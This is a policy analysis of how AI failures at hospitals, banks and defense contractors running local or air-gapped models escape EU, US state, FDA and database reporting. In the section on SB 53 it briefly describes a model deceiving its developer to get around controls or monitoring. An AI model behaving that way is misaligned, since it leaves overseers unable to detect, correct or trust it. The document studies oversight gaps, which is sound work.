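But Article 73 is much narrower in sectors with their own reporting rules. If a provider of a system for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act already has equivalent EU reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives critical infrastructure under the NIS 2 cybersecurity directive as an example. Article 73 itself applies the same limit to medical devices, whose other failures are reported under device rules. A bank may likewise have to report most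 failures under financial incident rules.

If the model that turns 0.5 mg into 5 mg when it summarizes a letter caused an overdose, the overdose would probably never appear in an Article 73 report. If the law does not treat the summarizing tool as a medical device, the tool is probably not high-risk and Article 73 does not apply. If the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the overdose is a matter for the device authorities.

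The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025, but even the draft came out after that date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted in the summer of 2026 that the final version was still unpublished, and it seems not to have appeared since. Providers therefore have only draft guidance on a binding article.

### What the 2026 postponement did to Article 73

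In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). These duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

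Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The compliance alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date for everything the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists Article 73 as in force since that day for high-risk systems in regulated products and describes the Omnibus as having brought the duty forward for them.

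In practice, Article 73 may have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. The EU has postponed both the rules in Section 1 of Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk and the deployer's duty in Section 3 to inform the provider. Until they apply, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a bank that doesn't inform its vendor of an incident isn't breaking Article 26.

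The amended Article 111(2) creates a larger gap. It exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the Chapter III duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so it includes the incident-reporting duty in Article 73. The provider of a credit-scoring system launched in October 2026 would then have no duty to report incidents, even in 2030, unless the design changed significantly. This reading would leave the August 2026 starting date with almost no effect, so lawmakers may not have intended it. Orrick describes the exemption as applying to the postponed requirements, which could leave Article 73 in force for older systems. The text supports the literal reading better, but a cautious provider would report anyway.

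Isolated sites will probably keep this exemption longest because they update less often. Replacing the model might count as a significant change of design and bring the system under the Act, so sites have another reason to keep an old version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer is, broadly, a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest AI companies do. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

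- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

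In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act originally counted only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, but its final version adopts California's definition of an incident.

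An ordinary failure in a hospital or bank falls outside both laws. A hospital that uses a model is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to report. The developer would not have to report the misplaced decimal point either, even if it heard about it, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. At 20 harms a month, the defect in the earlier example would injure more than 50 people within three months, but it still would not qualify, because the injuries would come from separate accidents at separate sites. The law covers only a single incident of a few specified kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon.

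The clause on deception is unusual because it covers events before anyone is hurt. It is also hard to apply to an isolated model, because it concerns a model that evades its developer's controls or monitoring, and on an air-gapped network the developer has no monitoring to evade. If the model deceived hospital staff instead, the clause would not clearly apply.

There seems to be no federal counterpart yet. Congress could pass one in 2027, but a federal law based on California's definition would leave out the same failures.

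### How public databases find their cases

Public databases accept a much wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, so the decimal error would qualify even if a pharmacist caught it in time. Anyone can submit a case, and the database ranks its most active contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor looks for cases in reputable news media and uses the OECD's narrower definition of an incident. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions, but it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes most failures of isolated systems.

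A failure on a closed network may not reach any of these collections, because several people who could disclose it have good reasons to say nothing. The patient who received the wrong dose may not know that an AI system summarized the letter. The clinician knows but has a duty of confidentiality and may fear blame. The hospital's lawyers would rather settle a claim than publicize it, and a journalist may not consider one overdose newsworthy.

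In the earlier example, one defect causes about 240 harms a year across 200 sites. If one in 100 led to a news story, which is a guess and may be too high, the databases would gain two or three entries a year. The stories would name different hospitals and might not name the model, so an editor would have little reason to connect them.

The databases are still useful. Sidhu and colleagues cite analyses that have used them to find recurring kinds of harm and to compare developers' expectations with what went wrong, and they note that publicity puts pressure on providers. But the entries are a poor guide to where AI fails, because the public can see consumer chatbots but not a bank's internal tools. The AI Incident Database is also hard to search by cause, because nobody has applied any of its several classification schemes to every entry.

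### What a report should ask for

The OECD, the European Commission, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, have each proposed what an AI incident report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three proposals.

| | OECD | CSET | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Context of use, usage rights, degree of autonomy, other systems involved | System cards, model cards and datasheets (developers' technical descriptions) | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
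| The cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the outset | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report |
| The harm | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it | Type and severity |
| The people affected | Many groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses | The people and organizations affected | Mainly users |

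The Commission's fields identify a product well, but failures at isolated sites often share the model inside the product. If 200 hospitals each build their own tool from the same open-weight model, an authority could receive 200 different product numbers and treat the faults as unrelated. The model cards that CSET asks for would normally name the model, although a hospital that has trained it further may not have written a new card.

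None of the fields in the comparison covers a model fingerprint or a count of uses, though a site that keeps the records described earlier could supply both in a minute.

The Commission's focus on users also fits hospitals and banks badly. For example, the user of a letter-summarizing tool is a doctor, but the person it harms is a patient who has never seen it. The template's "end date" is also ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether it means the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. When many hospitals run the same model, the fault can end at one and continue at the others, so a report should say that the date applies to one site.

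Questions about cause matter less at first. Hospital staff rarely know why a model misread a table, and they will guess if given a long form full of technical categories. To find a shared defect, it is enough to know what the model got wrong, which model it was and how the staff noticed. The Commission's approach of asking a few questions first and following up later seems to suit isolated sites better than the longer OECD and CSET forms, provided that someone does follow up.

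### How much reporting to require

CSET researchers have argued for mandatory reporting of every AI incident, whatever its severity, and of near misses. Some harms look trivial individually and serious only in total. Near misses also provide evidence much faster. Suppose pharmacists catch nine of every ten wrong doses in the earlier example. The 200 sites would then have about 180 near misses a month as well as the 20 harms. If staff reported everything, an authority would have ten reports of the defect in a day and a half, compared with about two weeks if they reported only harms.

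The usual objection to a duty to report everything is the burden on the people who write and read the reports. If staff reported a problem in 1% of the million monthly uses, the authority would receive 10,000 reports a month. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time, and only 2% of the reports would concern the wrong doses. Software could sort some of the reports, but an authority without enough staff would leave most of them unread. Sidhu and colleagues cite research for the related point that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk.

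Many European authorities are not ready even for the narrow duty. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked in the summer of 2026, five EU countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had formally notified the Commission of their contact points for the AI Act, and three more had done so provisionally. The deadline for designating the authorities had passed a year earlier.

A mixed system looks more workable, with short mandatory reports of serious harm and voluntary reports of near misses to a body that has the staff to read them. CSET researchers have also supported combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones from the public. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group prepared for the state's governor in 2025, favored a similar split between mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. For isolated systems, deployers would also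 have to file mandatory reports, since the developer often has nothing to report.

A wide mandate is also unreliable because it is hard to enforce when no one is harmed. A death or a wrongly refused loan leaves a victim who may complain, so an authority might discover that a site hid it. If a pharmacist corrects a dose on a closed network and the hospital doesn't report it, the authority has almost no way of finding out.

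## How hospitals run local models and report harm

Much of the public evidence about locally run models comes from hospitals. Several have described what they installed, what it cost and how staff use it, but hardly any have published how often it caused harm. A US hospital can report a harmful answer through its own event system, to a confidential reporting body or to the federal device regulator. These channels predate language models, and the regulator's rules are written for products that a company makes and sells to hospitals.

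### DeepSeek in China's top hospitals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that hospitals could use and modify for free. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced how quickly China's leading hospitals adopted it. They searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of the top 100 hospitals in a national ranking and recorded what each announcement said. The first hospital deployed the model on February 10. A month later, 33 hospitals had 37 deployments, and by the end of June, 48 hospitals had 58.

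| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments (of 58) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the deployment was private | 37 | 64% |
| Which version of the model it used | 26 | 45% |
| That it had assessed the model before use | 21 | 36% |
| Results of that assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Risks of the model | 5 | 9% |
| How it carried out the assessment | 0 | 0% |

"Private" here means not cloud-based. A private deployment was not necessarily on a closed network, let alone an air-gapped one, and one of the 37 deployments also had a cloud version. The other 21 announcements did not say where the model ran.

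The 55% that named no version would be hard to include in any search for a shared defect. The rest named R1, which is imprecise because DeepSeek used that name for both the full-size model and a family of much smaller ones. A model fingerprint would identify which one a hospital had.

Hospitals used these models for clinical work as well as paperwork. They stated diagnosis as a purpose for 60% of the deployments, and recommending treatment or medication for 40%. The hospitals that gave results reported accuracy of 90% to 100% for diagnosis and 85% to 95% for treatment. In the published studies that Jiang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek's diagnoses matched the known answer in 62% to 89% of cases, and experts' ratings of its treatment advice ranged from 64% to 87%.

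Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals tend to overstate performance and understate risk. They may well be right, but the hospitals may have tested easier or narrower tasks than the studies did, and nobody can check because none of the hospitals described its test cases or scoring. The studies are not strong evidence either, because half used 21 cases or fewer, most of the cases were simulated, and none tested a system that one of these hospitals had deployed.

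An announcement is also partly publicity. It can show that a hospital says it has a model, but if it does not mention testing, the hospital may still have tested the model. Jiang and colleagues accept this, though they point out that hospitals had very little time for a full assessment between the model's release and their own launches. Announcements are even less likely to report harm, because a hospital announcing a new system has had no time to see what goes wrong with it. The review found five announcements that mentioned invented content as a risk, but it did not count incidents. Fudan University Children's Hospital said it monitored the model's use in clinical decisions but gave no details. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly bind the companies that supply the technology, so hospitals had little legal pressure to say more.

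Later figures suggest that many of these systems get little use. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. Of these, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% had never used it for clinical documentation, which half of the 2025 deployments were meant to support. Participants were recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not be typical, and the 43.3% is a share of people, not of hospitals. Still, the results suggest that the number of installations should not be used to measure exposure, meaning how much staff use a system, because a hospital whose staff never use the model will report no harm from it.

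### What Brussels and Magdeburg measured

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has published one of the fullest accounts of a local model in daily use. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) explain in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* how they built an assistant into the hospital's patient record software. The assistant runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for other work. Patient data stay inside the hospital, but the system is not air-gapped because it fetches administrative documents from a Microsoft cloud through a controlled gateway.

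In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. They rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Their most common specific complaint was that the model had left something out. Only one physician reported invented content: the model had written that doctors were considering palliative care, which appeared nowhere in the record. (It happened to be true.)

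Anyone who counts only the ratings may record an incorrect answer as a success. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that the model had misreported an eye operation. The surgeon's letter described one procedure on each of two muscles, and the model assigned both procedures to the same muscle.

Saint-Luc then opened the assistant to the whole hospital. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations but gave only 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues concede that ratings alone aren't enough to supervise a system in routine use, and they suggest checking random samples of conversations or using a second model to screen for unsafe answers.

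The researchers deliberately did not measure patient outcomes, because they wanted to find out whether physicians would adopt the tool. A project team at the hospital reviews reported problems every month and can trace an answer to a specific version of the model. But the paper gives no count of errors that reached patients, and even a perfect count might have been zero. Users sent 20,225 messages in those five months. A defect that causes harm once in 50,000 uses, like the one in the earlier example, would be expected to cause 0.4 harms in that time, with about a two-in-three chance of causing none.

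The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, launched a local version of Meta's Llama 3.2 in March 2025 and surveyed the system's 322 registered users about their satisfaction two months later. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 91 who completed the survey, 63% used the system at least once a week and 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week.

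None of the ten questions in the Magdeburg survey were about errors or harm. Still, 12 people mentioned false answers, such as invented references, in a text box for wishes and comments. A direct question, like the one in the Bonn radiology survey, would probably have drawn more reports. The Magdeburg survey was also anonymous, so the team could not follow up with respondents to learn whether a false answer had affected anyone's care.

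Local models are expensive to run. Magdeburg put its cost at about €150 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), roughly ten times the price of a public cloud service. Hospitals with less money may have to use smaller models, which limits what they can automate. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on modest hardware at Lausanne University Hospital, using real French-language records. The best ones almost always found a sentence planted in a long letter, but all six summarized discharge letters poorly.

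In the Lausanne tests, the best small model scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 at finding the personal details that must be removed before a record is shared, while a program trained for the job scored 0.94. The best score for finding side effects of cancer treatment in discharge letters was 0.35. A hospital that can afford only a small general model should not count on it to search its notes for harm or to anonymize a report. Newer small models may do better, as may models given extra training, which Xu and colleagues did not try, but a hospital would need to test them on its own records.

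### One wrong dose in a US hospital

Suppose a US hospital runs a downloaded model on its own closed network to summarize referral letters, and the misplaced decimal point from the earlier example leads to an overdose that puts a patient in intensive care.

A nurse would normally file a report in the hospital's event system, the internal database for events such as falls, infections and medication errors. The system accepts any event, so at this stage it doesn't matter whether the tool is a medical device or who made it. But the report may never mention the model, because the nurse may see only that a doctor prescribed ten times the right dose, and file a medication error. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons why hospitals underreport harm from devices of all kinds: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it,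 or work where reporting is uncommon.

Some health systems have started to change their event-reporting systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes systems that let staff flag an event as AI-related and collect these events centrally. Flagging an event takes one click, but the person filing the report has to know that AI was involved. It seems safer to label every AI-written summary in the patient's record, so that someone investigating an overdose, for example, can see where the dose figure came from.

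### Patient Safety Organizations and their legal privilege

The hospital can then send the case to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), an outside body listed by the federal government that collects and analyzes reports from hospitals and other care providers. Congress created PSOs in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 because hospitals feared that anything they wrote about an error would be used in a lawsuit. The reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for its PSO are privileged, so courts cannot force anyone to hand them over, with narrow exceptions. The PSO must keep them confidential but can publish lessons after removing identifying details, and it has no power to punish.

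Patient safety organizations (PSOs) are fairly well suited to reports about isolated models. They accept reports of near misses as well as harm, and a hospital can report to one even if the tool isn't a regulated device or the hospital doesn't know who manufactured it.

The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or the original letter, so the patient can still sue and use both as evidence. It probably doesn't cover the model's ordinary logs either, since the hospital keeps those to run the system rather than for the PSO. A report to a PSO also does not replace any report that the law requires. A hospital would benefit from deciding before an incident which AI records belong to daily operations and which it prepares for the PSO.

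Privilege can also hinder warnings. The law restricts how a hospital may share its privileged analysis, so staff may hesitate to send it to the model's developer or to another hospital with the same model. They can instead send a short, separate note, written from the ordinary records, that gives the fingerprint, the kind of letter and the error but nothing about the patient.

Even when hospitals report harms from the same defect, the reports may go to different PSOs. In the earlier example, a defect causes 20 harms a month across 200 sites. Suppose staff recognize one in five, hospitals pass half of those to a PSO, and the hospitals are spread evenly over ten PSOs. Together the PSOs receive two reports a month, but each receives only one about every five months. To link the cases, the PSOs would have to compare them, and each report would have to name the model.

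ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, runs one of the largest PSOs, which holds more than 8 million reports of safety events. ECRI also runs a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, it added a route for reporting AI errors and near misses. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue public hazard reports when they see a wider risk. When hospitals download a model themselves, a public notice may be the only warning that can reach them all. However, the network is separate from ECRI's PSO, so the PSO's legal privilege may not cover reports sent to the network.

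### When the FDA has to be told

The last route is a report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. This route is available only if the letter-summarizing tool counts as a device. Software is generally a device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded most administrative software, and also some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. A tool that only summarizes letters probably falls outside the device rules, while one that calculates a dose from laboratory results is much closer to being a device.

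This distinction is not a very good guide to danger, since a summary with the wrong dose can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong recommendation. It is also hard to apply to a general assistant, because the same model may summarize a letter in one message and suggest a diagnosis in the next. At Saint-Luc, users asked for help with clinical decisions in 11% of conversations after the hospital-wide launch.

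If the tool is a device, the FDA's reporting rules depend on who made it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the manufacturer's duties, which are heavier than a hospital's.

| Event involving a device | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| It may have caused or contributed to a death | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | Reports to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days |
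| It may have caused or contributed to a serious injury | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | Reports to the manufacturer within 10 working days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| It malfunctioned in a way that could cause death or serious injury if repeated | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | May report voluntarily |

The overdose is a serious injury, so the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer. If it had bought the summarizing tool from a company that sells it for clinical use, that company would be the manufacturer and would have to report to the FDA. But this hospital downloaded the weights of a general-purpose model. The model's developer did not offer it for medical use, so the developer is probably not the manufacturer of a medical device. The hospital chose the medical purpose, wrote the instructions and connected the model to its letters, so the hospital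 itself is the most likely manufacturer.

In that case, the hospital would owe the report to itself. The FDA's rules for manufacturers mainly address companies that market devices, and the agency does not appear to have settled how they apply to a hospital that builds a tool from downloaded weights for its own use. A cautious hospital could file a voluntary report with the FDA that names both the model and the hospital's modifications. But if a hospital decided that its tool was not a device, nothing would force it to file one, and the FDA would be unlikely to find out.

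European law is clearer about responsibility. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant as a medium-risk (class IIa) in-house medical device, under a provision that lets hospitals make devices for their own use if they meet safety and quality requirements. The hospital therefore can't shift responsibility to the developer of Qwen when something goes wrong. It must review its experience with the device and correct problems. But the same provision exempts in-house devices from most of the EU's other device rules, apparently including the manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents. A failure may therefore go unreported outside the hospital, although national law can require more.

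### What the FDA has received about AI devices

Reports to the FDA go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Nearly everything researchers know about it concerns commercial AI products whose manufacturers are identifiable and legally required to report. Reporting is poor even for these products, although the conditions for it are much better than for home-built tools.

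Babic and colleagues set out to assess the roughly 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized. Their final dataset covers 823 devices and the 943 reports about them between 2010 and 2023. Two products account for 594 of these reports, or 63%: a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and an app that measures blood glucose. They may have the most reports because they are the most heavily used or because their makers are the most conscientious about reporting, rather than because they are the most dangerous. MAUDE does not record how much each device is used, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

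None of the 943 reports includes the event's location, 32% have no date, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lack a date and 13% lack an occupation. The event categories can be misleading. Manufacturers classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, but neither death's written account indicates that the device was to blame. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart scan wrongly came back negative, then found that its human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

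Some failures can't appear in a report about a single patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because each leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy, but the program is badly miscalibrated. One case is enough to reveal a misplaced decimal point, but a summarizing tool that leaves out allergies slightly more often than a doctor would is more like the miscalibrated program.

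Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months on changes to a device's training data and conditions of use, including checks for unstable results. These updates could catch failures that no clinician would notice in a single case, but they again depend on the manufacturer being able to see how customers use the product.

*AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, from Macquarie University in Australia, summarizes the university's more detailed review of what went wrong in 266 events from six years of MAUDE reports. In 82% of them, the problem was in getting data into the AI, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16%. Problems with how people used the device were more common among the harmful events than among the rest. Only 4% were near misses in which a user noticed the danger and stepped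 in. In the earlier example, where pharmacists catch nine of every ten wrong doses, near misses would be by far the largest group, so the low figure may mean that people rarely report them to the FDA.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 events for 36 devices, and *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* found 1,841 reports up to July 2025. The studies used different lists of devices and covered different periods, so the difference between their totals is not evidence of a trend.

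### Recalls without prior reports

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because it means someone has decided the product needs correcting. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorization. They also searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries.

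For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching public report of trouble in either source. The true number may be lower, because they matched records by device and company names and could have missed some. Still, the result suggests that manufacturers learn about many faults through complaints and their own tests, which the developer of a downloaded model lacks.

Devices that appeared in both sources had the highest recall rate, with 8 of 16 recalled. This does not prove that the databases give early warning. European safety notices announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may result from the same decision. The analysis also recorded only whether a device had ever appeared, not whether it appeared before the recall.

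The study mainly examined whether testing a device on patients beforehand makes a recall less likely. In the raw figures, 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other differences, with an estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates (1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%) largely overlap.

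*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of authorization, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. If faults in ordinary AI products tend to surface that early, hospitals should probably check a local model most closely in its first year.

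A recall also depends on knowing whom to notify, and the developer of a downloaded model has no customer list.

### Voluntary reporting since 2025

In September 2025 two US organizations tried to fill some of these gaps: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, advises hospitals to treat AI failures like any other patient safety event. It recommends that hospitals log these failures in their own event systems and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization (PSO) or a similar independent body. If the AI is a regulated device, it advises them to use the FDA's channels as well.

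The guidance calls this "blinded" reporting because other hospitals receive the lessons without the name of the hospital that reported. It covers more than the FDA's rules do, including documentation and scheduling tools, near misses, biased outputs and drops in performance after an update. The letter-summarizing tool would therefore qualify whatever its legal status. The two organizations prefer voluntary reports because they fear that a duty to report would hold back useful innovation, but this means a busy hospital can ignore the advice without consequences.

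Parts of the guidance also assume a vendor. Hospitals are advised to ask vendors how they tested a tool, agree with them on who monitors it, and stay in contact about updates and errors. A hospital that downloaded its model has to test it, monitor it, and keep track of updates and errors itself.

The Joint Commission followed up in June 2026 with a voluntary certification for hospitals. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it does not certify individual AI products and assesses five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Reporting to an outside body had its own heading in the guidance but is not one of the five areas. It may come under monitoring, though it is unclear whether a hospital has to send any reports to qualify.

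CHAI has been building a public registry of health AI. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) describes it as a place for model cards and a common way for vendors to submit information to health systems, with a test version running since late 2025. CHAI does not describe it as a place to report incidents. The registry could still help investigators identify products that share an underlying model, if the cards name that model. Tools that hospitals build for themselves will be missing unless the hospitals write cards for them.

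There is little evidence yet that many reports are arriving. Neither the Joint Commission nor CHAI appears to have published a count, and ECRI gave none when it opened its route for AI reports. In August 2026, almost a year after the guidance, ECRI said that health care still had no central way to track how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients, and it asked hospitals nationwide to send in cases.

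Some AI errors do seem to affect patient care. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and its respondents may have had a special interest in the subject, so these figures are weak evidence about hospitals in general. Still, another 35% were not sure whether they had seen a wrong output, even though most respondents hold jobs in which they would be expected to know.

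ECRI's figures also do not separate local models from hosted ones. A reporting form could distinguish them with one extra question about where the model ran. Without that question, even a large collection of reports would not show whether isolated systems failed more often than others or whether their failures went unreported.

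## How defense contractors run AI on closed networks and what they must report

US defense contractors must report leaked information, attacks on computers and defective equipment, in some cases within 72 hours. If an AI model gives a mechanic a wrong instruction, the contractor may have to report the badly repaired aircraft but not the model's error.

### What each kind of network allows

Engineering drawings and maintenance manuals for military equipment are often controlled unclassified information (CUI), which contractors must still protect. The Defense Department sets the rules for protecting it in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its collection of purchasing rules and contract clauses. The DFARS clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to secure their own systems that hold such information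 under NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard.

The clause does not require an air gap. A contractor can run an open-weight model on its own servers behind a firewall. It can also use a model in an outside cloud if the service meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security level or an equivalent, and the provider agrees to report attacks and preserve evidence. An ordinary chatbot subscription would not normally qualify. A contractor that fully isolates a model for unclassified work has therefore usually chosen to.

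Often only the contractor's own staff will have checked how closed the network is. The Department of War had planned to begin the second phase of CMMC, its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, in November 2026, but it suspended that step in July, according to its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). Contracts can still require contractors to assess themselves, and NIST SP 800-171 still applies.

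Contractors have fewer options for using AI in classified work. The department made the industrial security rules a federal regulation through a notice in the Federal Register (2020). These rules protect classified information that contractors receive or develop. Contractors process this information on systems that a government security office has approved. For most defense contractors, that office is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Staff on such a network can't reach a commercial AI service on the internet, so the contractor has to bring in a model and run it locally, or use a cloud built for classified work.

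### What companies have announced and what is in use

In June 2026 Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, announced the air-gapped product that Mitchell described, which is based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* adds that customers can keep retraining the models on new data and feedback inside their own environments, and that they control the audit records. The post describes what Palantir will build and what agencies can do, but it names no agency that has installed the product and gives no figures on use or errors.

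NVIDIA also argues that open models are more trustworthy because independent researchers can find flaws that a single organization might miss. This argument is fair for the Nemotron weights that anyone can download, but much weaker for a version an agency has retrained on secret data, because outside researchers will never see those weights.

The sworn statements in Anthropic's lawsuit are better evidence of actual use, but they concern contractors that host Claude for the government. It is much harder to find out whether contractors use isolated models for their own work, such as designing parts or writing repair procedures. Asianet Newsable reports that Palantir has a partnership with GE Aerospace, an Air Force contractor, but this is not evidence that a model is running on GE's closed networks. No contractor seems to have published anything like the Brussels hospital's account of its assistant.

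More isolation is likely because government policy now favors it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the memorandum's principles are likely to become contract requirements. Under such a contract, a vendor could in theory still receive error reports, but it could no longer fix a fault without the government's approval.

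### A wrong torque value and the duty to report it

Suppose a contractor overhauls transport aircraft for the Air Force, and its mechanics use a local model that answers questions by searching the maintenance manuals. The manual specifies a torque of 45 newton-meters for certain landing-gear bolts, but the model gives 54, even though nobody has hacked anything. A mechanic follows the answer, and the aircraft goes back into service with overtightened bolts that could crack.

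Five reporting duties might apply.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the wrong torque value count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident, unclassified network | Actions through computer networks that harm, or could harm, a system or its information | 72 hours | The Defense Department | Probably not |
| Cyber incident, classified network | A cyber incident on an approved classified system | Immediately | The department's security office | Probably not |
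| Loss of classified information | Actual or suspected loss or compromise | Promptly | The government security agency | No |
| Safety notice | A defect that could cause death, serious injury or major loss | 72 hours, then details within 5 working days | The contracting officers for that contract | Yes for the bolts, not for the model |
| Shared defect database | Counterfeit items, or widely used items with serious defects | 60 days | Government and industry | Probably not |

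Contractors must report a cyber incident on an unclassified network within 72 hours of discovering it. The Defense Department's 2026 rewrite of its purchasing rules did not change this requirement, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, says the requirement must also be included in grants and every other kind of agreement involving covered defense information.

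The clause's definition of a cyber incident covers "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that have an actual or potential adverse effect on a system or the information in it, and it does not mention an intruder. The mechanic sent the question over a network, and if the tool copied "54" into the aircraft's electronic maintenance record, that record is now wrong. A lawyer could argue that this is a reportable incident, but the argument would be weak because the rest of the clause is about compromised accounts, malicious software and forensic evidence.

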